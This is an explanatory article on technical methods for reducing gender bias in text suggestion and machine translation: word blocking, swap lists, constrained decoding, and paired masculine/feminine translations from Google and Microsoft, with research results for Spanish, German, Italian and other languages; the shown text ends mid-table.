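The best-known case of gender blocking is Smart Compose, a Gmail feature that suggests text as the user types. In January 2018, before its release, a Google research scientist typed "I am meeting an investor next week" and Smart Compose suggested "Do you want to meet him?" Product manager Paul Lambert told Reuters about this later that year, in interviews published by Global News as *Google blocks gendered pronouns like ‘her’ or ‘him’*. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019), the Google team's technical paper, adds that the word "nurse" led the feature to suggest "her".

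According to Lambert, a team of about 15 engineers and designers tried several workarounds, but none was free of bias or worth the trouble, so they banned gendered pronouns altogether. Google told Mashable that the ban was already in place when Smart Compose launched in May 2018 (*Google got rid of Smart Compose pronouns because humans are sexist*). The ban also applied to Smart Reply, which offers short ready-made answers.

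The ban made Google's Smart Compose only slightly less useful. Lambert said it affected fewer than 1 per cent of the cases in which the feature would have suggested something. Chen and colleagues removed any suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun, and the user typed the rest of the sentence. A translation system or a chatbot has to produce an answer, so the same ban would force it to reword.

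Google's next languages for Smart Compose were Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and French, all of which have grammatical gender. Google does not appear to have published how it handled gender in these languages or whether it extended the ban to them. Chen and colleagues discuss the multilingual model's accuracy and ease of maintenance, but their only examples of gender bias are in English. Prabhakar Raghavan, who had overseen Gmail's engineering, told Reuters that "in each language, the net of inappropriateness has to cover something different", but did not say what it had to cover in Spanish. Google's help page, *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*, lists English and these four languages, and warns only in general terms that language models can reflect human biases.

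Google knew that these languages raised a gender problem. In December 2018, Google Translate began giving masculine and feminine versions of single English words in the same four languages, as the language-industry news site Slator reported. The problem has grown since then because Gmail now drafts whole messages, which have room for many more gendered words than a three- or four-word suggestion. Gmail's "Help me write" feature was already available in Spanish and Portuguese when Google added Italian, French and German, as announced in *Help me write in Gmail now available in three additional languages* (2025).

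### The same suggestion in Spanish

In Spanish, the investor exchange could be *Voy a reunirme con un inversor la semana que viene. ¿Quieres conocerlo?* The word for "him" is *lo*, attached to the end of the verb *conocer*, "to meet". A list containing *él* and *ella*, the dictionary translations of "he" and "she", would let the suggestion through.

Adding *lo* and *la* to the list would also block uses that don't refer to people. *Lo* can stand for a masculine thing, so *¿Quieres leerlo?* can mean "Do you want to read it?" of a report, and *lo siento* means "I'm sorry". *La* is both "her" and the feminine "the", so blocking it would also block *la semana*, "the week". French has the same problem with *le* and *la*. Rescigno and colleagues note that Italian participles agree with an object pronoun that comes before them, as in *L'hai conosciuta?*, "Have you met her?" The pronoun *l'* is the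 same for a man and a woman, and only the *-a* of *conosciuta* shows that the person is a woman.

A pronoun ban would also miss gendered words in sentences that don't mention a third person. Chen and colleagues list an English suggestion that completes "Look f" as "Look forward to seeing you", which anyone can send. A common Spanish equivalent in business email is *Quedo atento a tu respuesta*, "I look forward to your reply", but a woman writes *Quedo atenta*. A system that suggests the masculine to everyone misgenders the women who use it, through an adjective that a pronoun ban doesn't cover.

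The effect of blocking a word also depends on how the software divides up words. Chen and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,000 whole words for English, so "him" was a single item that a program could drop. For the other four languages they used pieces of words, because a shared list of whole words would have made the system too slow. A model that uses pieces may build *conocerlo* from *conocer* and *lo*, and a program that blocks the piece *lo* blocks it in every word built with it.

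In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of overblocking in Italian. They had two language models play Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using certain other words. In one version, a program blocked every vocabulary item that shared a beginning with a forbidden word's stem. One card forbade *per la miseria*, an exclamation of surprise. Because it contains *per* ("for") and *la* ("the"), the program blocked 2,171 items, including common function words and unrelated words such as *larghezza* ("width").

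A second version checked each word after the model completed it and went back to replace any forbidden one. With Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, both versions eliminated forbidden words. When the researchers only instructed the model to avoid them, about 7 per cent of descriptions still contained one. In a small test of usefulness, people guessed the word from 38 per cent of the descriptions written under blocking and 23 per cent of those written under instructions alone. But about 6 per cent of the descriptions written under blocking switched into another language.

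These results probably overstate how well blocking would work for gender. Taboo forbids a few content words, which a model can usually paraphrase, whereas Spanish has no synonym for *la*. Matching only complete words would avoid blocking *larghezza*, but it would not show whether the *lo* in a particular sentence refers to an investor or a report.

### When the user has already stated the gender

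Spanish also removes part of the original problem. In English, "an investor" doesn't indicate the person's gender, so any gendered pronoun the model suggests is a guess, whereas a Spanish writer usually has to choose between *un inversor* and *una inversora*. After *una inversora*, the correct suggestion is *¿Quieres conocerla?*, because the pronoun agrees with the noun. A ban on feminine pronouns would suppress correct and useful suggestions like this one, most often where the user has written the feminine form.

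The masculine is less clear, because *un inversor* may be a masculine generic. *Una persona*, like the French *la personne*, takes feminine pronouns whatever the person's gender.

The guess therefore comes earlier in the sentence. If the user has typed only *Voy a reunirme con* ("I am meeting"), a model with a masculine default will tend to suggest *un inversor*, which contains no pronoun for a filter to block. A Spanish version of Google's rule would have to block gendered articles and nouns when the person's gender is unknown, and allow them when the user has already indicated it. That requires working out who each word refers to, which is much harder than matching words against a list.

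### How many words a filter would have to catch

In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) built a set of translations called mGeNTE to test whether models can translate into gender-neutral wording. For each of four languages, they took 1,500 sentences that mention people from European Parliament proceedings, and annotators marked every word that showed a person's gender. In half of the sentences the English original states the gender, for example with "Mr" or "she", and in the other half it does not.

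| Language | Gendered words | Different gendered words | Average per sentence, gender stated | Average per sentence, gender not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 4,115 | 802 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Spanish | 4,363 | 644 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| German | 3,977 | 613 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Greek | 3,736 | 743 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

A complete English pronoun list has about eight entries ("he", "him", "his", "himself" and the feminine equivalents). A Spanish list would need 644 entries just to cover these 1,500 sentences, and other texts would add more. Savoldi and colleagues say the Italian and Greek lists are longer because these languages also mark gender on verb forms. German has the fewest gendered words where the English leaves gender open, probably because many of those sentences concern groups, such as citizens or colleagues, and German articles and adjectives don't show gender in the plural.

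A filter is more likely to miss a gendered word when a sentence contains several. Suppose it catches each one 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent. It would then catch every gendered word in 86 per cent of sentences with three such words (close to the Spanish average), 77 per cent of those with five, and 60 per cent of those with ten. One missed word is enough to reveal the gender, and if the filter has changed the words around it, the sentence may also be ungrammatical. Real errors would not be independent, because a filter that lacks a word misses it every time, so the failures would cluster in certain professions and phrases.

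The counts overstate how often gender comes up in ordinary text, because Savoldi and colleagues chose the sentences for their gendered words. They also edited several hundred sentences per language, largely to balance the masculine and feminine examples. They cite Müller-Spitzer and colleagues (2024), who found that inclusive wording would change under 1 per cent of the words in German newspaper and magazine writing. That figure is compatible with the counts, because even at 1 per cent of words, a text with 20-word sentences would have a word to change in about every fifth sentence. Texts about people, such as references or medical notes, would have many more.

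### Swapping and rewriting words

A filter can replace a word instead of blocking it. The easiest version is a swap list that turns "he" into "she" and "actor" into "actress". This works fairly well in English, although "her" can correspond to either "him" or "his". *Matriarchy Classics* (2026) presents a mainly rule-based program that swaps the gendered words in classic novels and leaves every other word unchanged. Asking a chatbot to do this was unreliable. When given the opening of *The Great Gatsby* in July 2026, ChatGPT made errors that a reader could find only by proofreading against the original. The paper attributes these errors to the model's learned gender biases, which make some swapped phrases statistically unlikely.

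Swap lists fail in languages with agreement. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of *el ingeniero experto*, "the skilled engineer". Replacing *ingeniero* with *ingeniera* produces *el ingeniera experto*, which is ungrammatical unless *el* also becomes *la* and *experto* becomes *experta*.

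They also showed what happens when a model learns from such text. They trained small language models on Wikipedia sentences, with and without swapped copies, and compared the log-likelihoods of various phrases, where a number closer to zero means a likelier phrase. After training on crudely swapped Spanish, the ungrammatical *El ingeniera bueno* ("the good engineer") rose from −32.2 to −27.1, which made it likelier than the correct masculine phrase at −27.8. The correct feminine phrase, *La ingeniera buena*, barely moved, from −31.3 to −31.6. The swapping had taught the model bad grammar without making the female engineer any likelier. (The paper reports that the stereotype gap for this example grew from 3.7 to 6.2, but its own likelihoods give 3.8.)

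Hand-written agreement rules help only partly. For Spanish, Zmigrod and colleagues wrote rules linking articles and adjectives to their nouns, and tested them on 136 sentences in which a person's gender had to change. Of the gender changes the rules made to other words, 97 per cent were correct, but the rules changed only 51 per cent of the words that needed changing. At that rate, all three words in a sentence with three such words would be changed about one time in seven, so the 95 per cent in the illustration above is generous. In Hebrew, where the rules also had to cover verbs, they changed 40 per cent of the words that needed it.

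A statistical model of agreement raised these figures to about 74 per cent in Spanish and 62 per cent in Hebrew. It still made mistakes on phrases such as *él es un ingeniero y escritor*, "he is an engineer and a writer". Both nouns must change because they describe the same man, but grammar alone does not show this, since nouns joined by "and" can have different genders.

Later tools are better but still make many mistakes. *GeNRe* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) presents a program that replaces French masculine plurals with collective nouns, so that *les soldats* ("the soldiers") becomes *l'armée* ("the army"). The grammatical gender of *armée* is fixed and does not indicate the gender of the soldiers. The program looks up the noun in a dictionary of 315 entries, finds the words that depend on it, and changes their gender and number to match the replacement. About 75 per cent of the changed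 words had the right form, and the researchers counted 169 grammatical errors in 500 test sentences. In one sentence, the program correctly replaced "actors" with a singular collective noun but left the verb "want" in the plural.

The method also has limited scope, because many professions have no collective noun and a collective noun cannot refer to a single person. Doyen and Todirascu tried Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, on the same task. When they gave it the dictionary's replacement, its output was about as close to the human-written versions as the rules' output was. When they did not, its output was hardly closer to those versions than the unedited sentences were, partly because the model chose unsuitable or non-existent collective nouns.

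Some filters introduce their own bias by treating the masculine as neutral. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026), a study of German résumés, used rules that changed *Beraterin* ("female consultant") to the masculine *Berater*, which German readers tend not to take as neutral. For pairs such as *Kaufmann* and *Kauffrau* ("salesman" and "saleswoman"), the rules produced a combined form, *Kauf-mann/-frau*.

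This was reasonable for their purpose, because they wanted to know whether anything else in the text revealed gender. They had several models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, write résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles, each combined with 40 male and female names. They then removed the names, applied the rules and trained a simple classifier on word frequencies. The classifier could still reliably distinguish résumés written for men from those written for women. The models had used different words for equally qualified men and women, and the words that revealed gender were formally gender-neutral, so a list of gendered forms would not have included them.

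## Steering the search towards the right gender

Blocking and swapping words often break agreement. A constraint on the search can instead use the model's probabilities to select articles, nouns and adjectives that agree. *First the Worst* (Saunders, Sallis and Byrne, 2021) uses this approach to correct gender in translations from English into German, Spanish and Hebrew, without retraining the translation models. The method is for sentences where the English specifies a person's gender and the translation gets it wrong.

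### Two searches and a selection step

Suppose a model translates "The doctor finished her shift" as *El médico terminó su turno*, which makes the doctor a man. Spanish *su* means both "his" and "her", so only *El médico* marks the doctor's gender.

The program looks up each word in an inflection table, which lists the masculine and feminine forms of words in the target language. The table pairs *el* with *la* and *médico* with *médica*. The program combines these options into a lattice, a network in which each path is one possible sentence. The four paths here begin *el médico*, *la médica*, *la médico* and *el médica*.

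The model then translates the English sentence again, but the beam search can now follow only paths in the lattice. This produces a list of candidates that differ only in their gendered forms, ranked by the model's probabilities. The table and lattice come from *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, which used a second, debiased model to score the paths. Saunders and colleagues instead used the same model for both searches.

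A separate step chooses among the candidates. A coreference program, which identifies words that refer to the same person, links "her" to "the doctor". An aligner finds the corresponding Spanish words, and a morphological analyser identifies their gender. A candidate gets one point for each of these words that matches the pronoun's gender. The step then selects the candidate with the most points, using probability to break ties. The probabilities in this table are invented, and the points assume that the aligner links both Spanish words to "the doctor".

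| Candidate | Model's probability | Points if the source has "her" | Points if it has "his" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *El médico terminó su turno* | 0.30 | 0 | 2 |
| *La médica terminó su turno* | 0.05 | 2 | 0 |
| *La médico terminó su turno* | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| *El médica terminó su turno* | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |

With "her" in the source, the program chooses *La médica*, although the model gives it one sixth the probability of *El médico*. The points don't cover other gendered words in the sentence, such as *cansado* or *cansada*. The tie-break usually selects the right form of those, because the model gives matching endings a higher probability.

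### Why more candidates are not enough

Saunders and colleagues tested each part of the method on the WinoMT sentences. In the table, "known" means the program received the test's own labels for the person and the gender, and "inferred" means it had to work them out.

| Beam width | Method | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ordinary search | 60.1% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| 4 | Lattice only | 59.1% | 48.3% | 47.4% |
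| 4 | Selection only, known | 66.5% | 53.9% | 52.0% |
| 4 | Lattice and selection, known | 77.9% | 55.7% | 54.5% |
| 20 | Ordinary search | 59.0% | 46.4% | 46.8% |
| 20 | Selection only, known | 74.3% | 63.5% | 59.3% |
| 20 | Lattice and selection, known | 84.2% | 66.3% | 65.3% |
| 20 | Lattice and selection, inferred | 81.8% | 63.5% | 62.8% |

The lattice alone changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. The lattice includes the original translation, and the same model scores it again, so it usually comes first again. The second search adds *La médica* to the list, but a system that prints the most probable candidate still prints *El médico*. Widening an ordinary beam from 4 to 20 slightly lowered accuracy in all three languages.

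Selection alone helped only when the list already contained a correct version. In a few randomly chosen German examples, the candidates from ordinary search differed mostly in synonyms and verb tenses. For "The broker called the client because she had new stocks to recommend", all four candidates began with the masculine *Der Makler*. The lattice search added a version with *Die Maklerin*, and the selection step chose it.

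The lattice also wastes places in the beam, because the inflection table changes the gender of words for things as well as people. For a sentence about a laborer who hands in an application because he wants a job, the three alternatives changed only the words around "application" and "job". Two of them contained the ungrammatical *die Job*. Each word with two forms doubles the number of paths, so ten such words give 1,024 paths, far more than a beam of 20 can keep. Accuracy rose most between beam widths 4 and 8, and the gains shrank beyond 12.

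About a third of the Spanish and Hebrew translations were wrong even with the correct gender supplied. These languages may be harder because more words have to change together. But the German model was trained on news and web text and the Spanish one on United Nations documents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grammar.

With known genders and a beam of 20, the masculine–feminine gap fell from 38.4 to 8.1 points in Spanish and from 21.1 to 4.9 in Hebrew. In German it went from 18.6 to −3.6, slightly favouring the feminine. When the program inferred the genders on general test texts, BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, stayed within 0.3 points of ordinary search. But WinoMT scores only the occupation word, so the gap figures don't show whether adjectives and verbs agreed with it.

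Selection also improved a model that had already been debiased. With a beam of 20, the model retrained on sentences about professions scored 62.1 per cent in Spanish, and selection with inferred genders raised this to 73.9 per cent. The retrained model evidently still produced correct translations that it did not rank first.

### What each language needs

The coreference program works on the English sentence, so it serves every target language, but the other tools depend on the target language. Saunders and colleagues built the German and Spanish inflection tables by running morphological analysers over large vocabulary lists, and used fixed rules for Hebrew. They also needed an aligner for each language pair and a way to identify the gender of the translated words.

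Any of these tools can fail, and so can the search. In "The teacher explained the situation to the chief and felt understood by her", "her" refers to the chief. The four German candidates in the lattice varied the gender of the teacher and the pronoun, but all of them kept the masculine *dem Chef*, so the selection step had no correct candidate to choose.

*NeuroLogic Decoding* (2020) presents a more direct constraint, which states as a logical formula which words must and must not appear. Applied to the Spanish example, the rule for a female doctor would be:

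(*médica* appears) and not (*médico* appears)

The paper tested German and French. When a coreference model inferred the genders, WinoMT accuracy rose from 60.5 to 91.0 per cent in German and from 53.0 to 81.0 per cent in French. With known genders, accuracy reached 95.0 per cent in German and 89.9 per cent in French. With inferred genders, the stereotype gap fell from 13.3 to 4.3 points in German and from 19.3 to 1.7 points in French.

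These scores are higher than those for the lattice method, but the formula requires the output to contain the noun that WinoMT checks. It also fixes the choice of noun in advance, so a model that would otherwise write *doctora* has to write *médica*. The developer still needs a dictionary with both forms of every occupation.

### When the source does not state a gender

"The doctor was tired" contains no pronoun for the selection step to match. Every candidate gets the same score, so the method selects the most probable one, which again uses *El médico*. It leaves the model's default gender unchanged when nothing else in the sentence determines the gender. The same applies to the other person mentioned in a typical WinoMT sentence, whose gender the English doesn't specify, and to a speaker who says "I'm tired".

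A user or an earlier sentence can sometimes supply the missing gender information. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a news sentence about a politician, "Calderon, who had led polls before election day". German needs *der* or *die* for "who", and the model ranked the version with *der* first. The selection step chose *die* when it was given the information from earlier sentences that Calderon was a woman. The researchers warn against guessing gender from names, since many names are not gendered and a name's usual gender may be wrong for a particular person.

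They also tested whether selection could find new gender-neutral forms. They took 1,826 WinoMT sentences with "they" and edited German translations to contain placeholders, so that *der Mitarbeiter* ("the employee") became *DEFNOM MitarbeiterNEND*. A later program could replace *DEFNOM* with a new article such as *dier* and *NEND* with an ending such as *_in*. They added one placeholder translation to each list of masculine candidates and gave it the list's average log-likelihood. The selection step retrieved it in 92 per cent of cases.

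The test was artificial because the researchers wrote the placeholders into the translations, so the model did not have to produce any new forms. The placeholders were also easy to recognise, and each list contained only one translation with them. The result shows that selection can find a new form that is already in the list, but not that a model can write one or make the rest of a German sentence agree with it.

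### Steering each word as the model writes it

Two later methods change the decoder's choices at each step, so they don't need a list of finished candidates. *Integrating Language Models into Direct Speech Translation* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2023) deals with systems that translate spoken English directly into Spanish, French or Italian text. When a speaker says "I'm new to this area", these systems tend to infer the speaker's gender from the voice and still favour masculine forms.

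For each language, the researchers trained two additional language models, one on sentences such as *Soy nueva en esta zona*, with a feminine speaker, and one on masculine equivalents. During translation, they combined the relevant model with the translation system. The decoder looks for the sentence *y* with the highest value of:

log *p*(*y* | speech) − *a* log *q*(*y*) + *b* log *g*(*y*)

Here *p* is the translation system's probability and *g* is the gender-specific model's. *q* estimates what the translation system would write regardless of the recording, and subtracting it removes part of the system's masculine default. The weights *a* and *b* set the strength of each adjustment.

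Accuracy on feminine words about the speaker rose from 45.7 to 76.7 per cent in Spanish, from 52.0 to 79.2 in French and from 49.5 to 74.9 in Italian. Accuracy on masculine words also rose. To simulate speakers whose voices don't match their gender, the researchers required feminine forms for male voices, and accuracy across the three languages rose from 26.1 to 58.1 per cent. But the system must know the speaker's gender in advance, and the unoptimised version ran about 40 per cent slower. Word pieces caused problems here too, because the vocabulary kept *maestro* ("teacher") whole but split *maestra* into *maes* and *tra*, which may make feminine forms harder to learn.

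In *How Transferable are Attribute Controllers on Pretrained Multilingual Translation Models?*, Liu and Niehues (2023) trained a classifier to recognise masculine and feminine language from a translation model's internal activations. At each step of decoding, they adjusted the activations towards the gender they wanted. This method changes the model's activations but not its weights, so it is not strictly an output-level constraint.

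Liu and Niehues trained the classifier only on short Spanish sentences, but it transferred to Italian and French. Accuracy on feminine forms rose from 58.8 to 75.0 per cent in Spanish, from 53.8 to 72.3 in Italian and from 55.3 to 67.8 in French. An inflection table for Spanish does not help with Italian, which is why Liu and Niehues rule out methods that work on surface vocabulary.

Retraining the model on the same Spanish sentences worked better, reaching 90.2 per cent in Spanish, 83.6 in Italian and 78.9 in French, with a small loss of translation quality. Decoding with the classifier was also slow, and it had little effect where the model strongly favoured one form. In a parallel experiment on politeness, it raised formal wording in Italian only from 3.2 to 18.7 per cent.

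### What replaced these methods

Researchers have largely stopped working on gender-constrained beam search. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 papers and found 51 that proposed a way to reduce bias, only seven of which worked during decoding. Recent studies of large language models mostly put the desired gender in the prompt. The models that Saunders and colleagues corrected are also out of date. *HALF* (2025) reports bias scores based on WinoMT, where a lower score means more equal performance on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. In Spanish, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.121 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.391, so the problem had shrunk in the better models but not disappeared.

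Prompts are much easier to set up than lattices. In *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024) told ChatGPT 3.5 the speaker's gender, and it got 94 to 97 per cent of gendered words right in Spanish, French and Italian. The classifier method scored 79 to 84 per cent on the same test, though with a much smaller translation model.

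Specifying one person's gender in a prompt can make the model less accurate about another person in the same sentence. Lee and colleagues tested ChatGPT on WinoMT sentences that mention two people and use a pronoun to show the gender of one. When the prompt gave the opposite gender for the other person, ChatGPT's Spanish accuracy for the person with the pronoun fell from 62.4 to 39.2 per cent. When the prompt gave both people's genders, it rose to 84.3 per cent.

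A language model can also do the coreference step. In *Can Explicit Gender Information Improve Zero-Shot Machine Translation?*, Tran, Vu and colleagues (2025) had a Llama model infer each person's gender from sentences with a gendered pronoun, and it was right 99.34 per cent of the time. They then added the inferred gender to the translation prompt, as in "carpenter (female)". This usually raised general quality scores slightly in German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, but wrong labels lowered them. They did not report how often the translations had the right gender.

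Parts of the older method are still in use. Constrained decoding is now often used to keep computer-readable output valid, and *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues) proposes a similar two-step procedure for this, generating a draft first and then a constrained version. Translation researchers still generate many candidates, up to 1,024 per sentence in *When is more search useful?* (Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins, 2026), but they choose among them using automatic quality metrics, not gender.

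Selecting translations for quality does little to reduce the skew towards masculine forms. *Watching the Watchers* (2024) tested this with English sentences that left the gender open. TowerInstruct produced 50 translations of each sentence into six languages, including Spanish and German, and a quality metric picked the best. On a scale where zero means equal numbers of masculine and feminine matches and negative values mean more masculine ones, the ordinary translations scored −45.7. Those selected with one metric scored −46.8 and those selected with another scored −43.5, although both metrics improved general quality. Most of the metrics in the study scored masculine versions higher than equivalent feminine ones.

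A metric may also fail to score the right gender higher when the source states it. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *FairQE* that one widely used metric, COMETKiwi 22, scored the correct version higher in 99.2 per cent of German cases but only 55.3 per cent of Hindi ones, little better than chance. Their method uses a language model to write versions of the translation with the gender changed, much as the inflection table did, and compares the scores. This raised the Hindi figure to 74.0 per cent.

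The closest recent relative of the 2021 method is also for Hindi. *Cultural Fidelity in English-to-Hindi Translation* (2026) describes a program that has GPT-4o mini write five translations and picks the one with the highest value of:

0.35 × quality + 1.0 × gender preserved − 0.35 × gender hidden

The last term penalises grammatical constructions that hide a person's gender. In *usne kitab parhi*, which can mean "he read the book" or "she read the book", the verb agrees with the book and the pronoun fits either sex. If the English has "she", this translation loses that information, so the program favours a translation that keeps it. For a developer who wants neutral wording, the same sentence would be a good result, so the penalty would have to become a reward.

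## Showing both the masculine and the feminine version

Steering the search helps only when the source or the user specifies a gender. When neither does, a translation service can avoid guessing by showing a masculine and a feminine version and letting the user choose. Google Translate is the best-known example.

### Google's first design

In December 2018, Google introduced paired translations from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, but only for single words. *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* (Kuczmarski, 2018) announced pairs for whole sentences as well when translating from Turkish into English. The Turkish *o bir doktor* now produced "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor".

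*Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2018) describes a three-step process for Turkish. First, a classifier decides whether the sentence leaves someone's gender open. A list of pronouns would not be enough, because Turkish often omits them. For example, *Biliyor mu?* can mean either "Does she know?" or "Does he know?" Google trained the classifier on thousands of human-labelled sentences and estimated that about 10 per cent of Turkish queries were ambiguous.

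Next, the translation model produces the two versions. Google had sorted its training translations into feminine, masculine and ungendered, and trained the model to follow a gender marker at the start of the input. Finally, a program checks that each version has the specified gender and that the two are otherwise identical. If the versions fail this check, the user sees only the default translation.

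The last check discarded many usable pairs. The model wrote the two versions separately, so it might produce "She is a good doctor" and "He is a fine doctor". Both translations are acceptable, but the program rejected the pair because the wording differed. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) reports that when Google applied the design to more languages, the system failed to show pairs for up to 40 per cent of eligible queries. Each new source language also needed its own classifier and a large amount of labelled data.

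### Translating first and changing the gender afterwards

The 2020 design starts with a single ordinary translation. If that translation makes a gender-neutral phrase gendered in English, a second model rewrites it in the other gender, and a final check confirms that only the gender has changed. Because the second version is an edit of the first, the two rarely differ in other wording.

To train the rewriter, Google automatically swapped the pronouns in English sentences. When a pronoun had two possible replacements, as "her" can become "him" or "his", a language model picked the more likely one. The rewriter produced the requested gender 99 per cent of the time. Google used this design to translate Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian and Persian into English. When the system showed both a masculine and a feminine translation, it was right to do so 97 per cent of the time.

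Johnson also reports a measure called bias reduction, in which "bias" means choosing a gender that the source does not state:

bias reduction = (old rate of bias − new rate of bias) / old rate of bias

If a system made such a choice 90 per cent of the time and now does so 45 per cent of the time, the reduction is 50 per cent. For Turkish, the reduction rose from 60 per cent under the first design to 95 per cent under the second, and it was at least 90 per cent for the other three languages. But a pair counts as unbiased whatever the model would have written if it had given only one version. The model may still default to the masculine for a doctor, and the user sees that default whenever the system fails to show a pair.

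These figures cover only translation into English. Google introduced paired translations from English into Spanish at the same time, but produced them with the older three-step design.

### Why rewriting is easier in English

Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian and Persian have no gendered pronouns, so a "he" or "she" in an English translation usually has a gender that the translation system added. A rewriter that makes everyone the same gender can change every pronoun without working out which person each one refers to. For example, it can turn "She gave her her umbrella" into "He gave him his umbrella".

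Gendered nouns make the task harder. *GATE X-E* (Rarrick, Naik and colleagues, 2024) discusses the sentence "He asked his sister if she would visit". If the Turkish original has *kardeş*, "sibling", neither person's gender is specified. Each can be masculine, feminine or neutral in English, so there are nine possible versions. If the original has *kız kardeş*, "sister", then "sister" and "she" must stay, and only three versions are possible.

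GATE X-E, a Microsoft test set, has about 1,250 to 1,850 sentences in each of the same four languages, with human translations into English. Rarrick and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write all-feminine, all-masculine and all-neutral versions of the translations, and counted only exact matches with the human versions as correct. When the original translation used one gender throughout and only pronouns marked it, GPT-4 was right 96 to 99 per cent of the time. When the sentences contained gendered nouns, it was right 53 to 76 per cent of the time. Some of the mismatches were acceptable alternatives, and GPT-4 is far behind the models of 2026. But in the Turkish sentences with gendered nouns, which a native speaker checked, more than half of the errors were nouns that GPT-4 should have changed but didn't.

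In Spanish, most sentences about people involve nouns or adjectives of this kind. Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, a paper from Apple, use the example "The secretary was angry with the boss". It has four correct translations:

| Secretary | Boss | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| man | man | *El secretario estaba enojado con el jefe* |
| man | woman | *El secretario estaba enojado con la jefa* |
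| woman | man | *La secretaria estaba enojada con el jefe* |
| woman | woman | *La secretaria estaba enojada con la jefa* |

Five words in the sentence mark gender. Changing them independently would give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, 28 of which break agreement. To change only the secretary's gender, a program must alter *el*, *secretario* and *enojado*, and leave the second *el* and *jefe* alone.

A sentence with *n* people of unknown gender has 2ⁿ versions, so two people give four and three give eight. If the secretary is angry with the boss and the lawyer, each of the four versions for the secretary and the boss can end in *y el abogado* or *y la abogada*. A service that offers only an all-masculine and an all-feminine version leaves out half of the versions for two people and three quarters for three. It can't handle the common case of a sentence about a man and a woman unless the English states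 one of their genders.

### Microsoft's test set and rewriter

In March 2023, Microsoft introduced paired translations from English into Spanish, French and Italian. Microsoft's *Bing Search* gives the example "Let's get our lawyer's opinion on this issue", which has *nuestra abogada* in one Spanish version and *nuestro abogado* in the other. The system must also recognise when the gender of only one of two people is ambiguous. In "The lawyer met her driver at the hotel lobby", an example from Microsoft's *Bing's gendered translations tackle bias in translation* (2023), the lawyer is a woman and only the driver's gender is open.

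The company tested its method on GATE (Rarrick, Naik and colleagues, 2023), a set of roughly 2,000 English sentences for each of the three languages. Linguists collected or wrote the sentences, each with at least one person whose gender is unspecified, and supplied a translation for every combination of genders. Most sentences have one such person, but 323 in the Spanish set, 444 in the French and 762 in the Italian have two or more.

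Microsoft's rewriter works much like the lattice method, except that grammatical rules remove inconsistent combinations before a translation model scores the rest. If no candidate scores close to the original translation, the system shows only the original. Precision here is the share of rewrites that are correct, and recall is the share of all test sentences that get a correct rewrite.

| Language | Masculine to feminine: precision | Recall | Feminine to masculine: precision | Recall |
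|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95% | 40% | 97% | 50% |
| French | 91% | 27% | 97% | 28% |
| Italian | 91% | 32% | 96% | 47% |

The rewriter was usually right when it produced a second version, but in most cases it produced none, partly because it was designed to skip sentences longer than 20 words to save time. Its recall was lower for masculine-to-feminine rewrites, which are the ones needed to correct a masculine default.

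The researchers also ran 200 of the sentences through Microsoft's complete Spanish system and an unnamed online service that offered pairs. Microsoft's system had 97 per cent precision and 41 per cent recall, and the other service had 96 per cent precision and 14 per cent recall. On sentences where the speaker would probably know the person's gender, so that a masculine generic was less likely, recall rose to 50 per cent for Microsoft's system and 21 per cent for the other service. The linguists chose GATE's sentences to be difficult, so both services may cover more of what people ordinarily type. Every sentence mentions someone whose gender is ambiguous, so the test can't measure how often a service offers a pair when the English specifies the gender.

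Rarrick and colleagues found two kinds of error in Google Translate in March 2023. It gave only a masculine version of a sentence about a director who was astonished by a community's response. For "I'd rather be a nurse than a lawyer", it gave two versions but kept "nurse" feminine in both. Both nouns describe the speaker, so the masculine version should have had *enfermero* and *abogado*.

### A choice for each person

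Garg and colleagues avoid writing out every version by putting both forms into a single translation:

(*El secretario* / *La secretaria*) *estaba* (*enojado* / *enojada*) *con* (*el jefe* / *la jefa*)

The system links the first two choices to "secretary" and the third to "boss". If the user makes the secretary a woman, both linked phrases change. A sentence about four people still has 16 possible versions, but the model writes it once and the user makes four choices.

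To teach the model these links, the researchers added a term to the usual training objective, which training tries to make as small as possible:

total loss = translation loss − (λ / *k*) × Σ log *P*(*i*, person *i*)

Here *k* is the number of places with a choice, *P*(*i*, person *i*) is the attention from place *i* to the English word for the person it describes, and λ sets the weight of the added term. The loss falls as attention to the right word increases. When the model is in use, each choice is assigned to the English word that receives the most attention.

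Ordinary translations don't contain such choices, so the researchers created training data automatically. One program found the people whose gender was ambiguous, and a translation model then produced all-masculine and all-feminine versions using the lattice search described earlier. Other programs merged the versions and linked each difference to a person. The test set combined GATE with sentences in which the English states the gender, so it penalised systems for offering unnecessary choices.

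| Target language | Precision in offering choices | Recall in offering choices | Reference choices reproduced | Choices linked to the right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94.3% | 92.0% | 66.4% | 92.5% |
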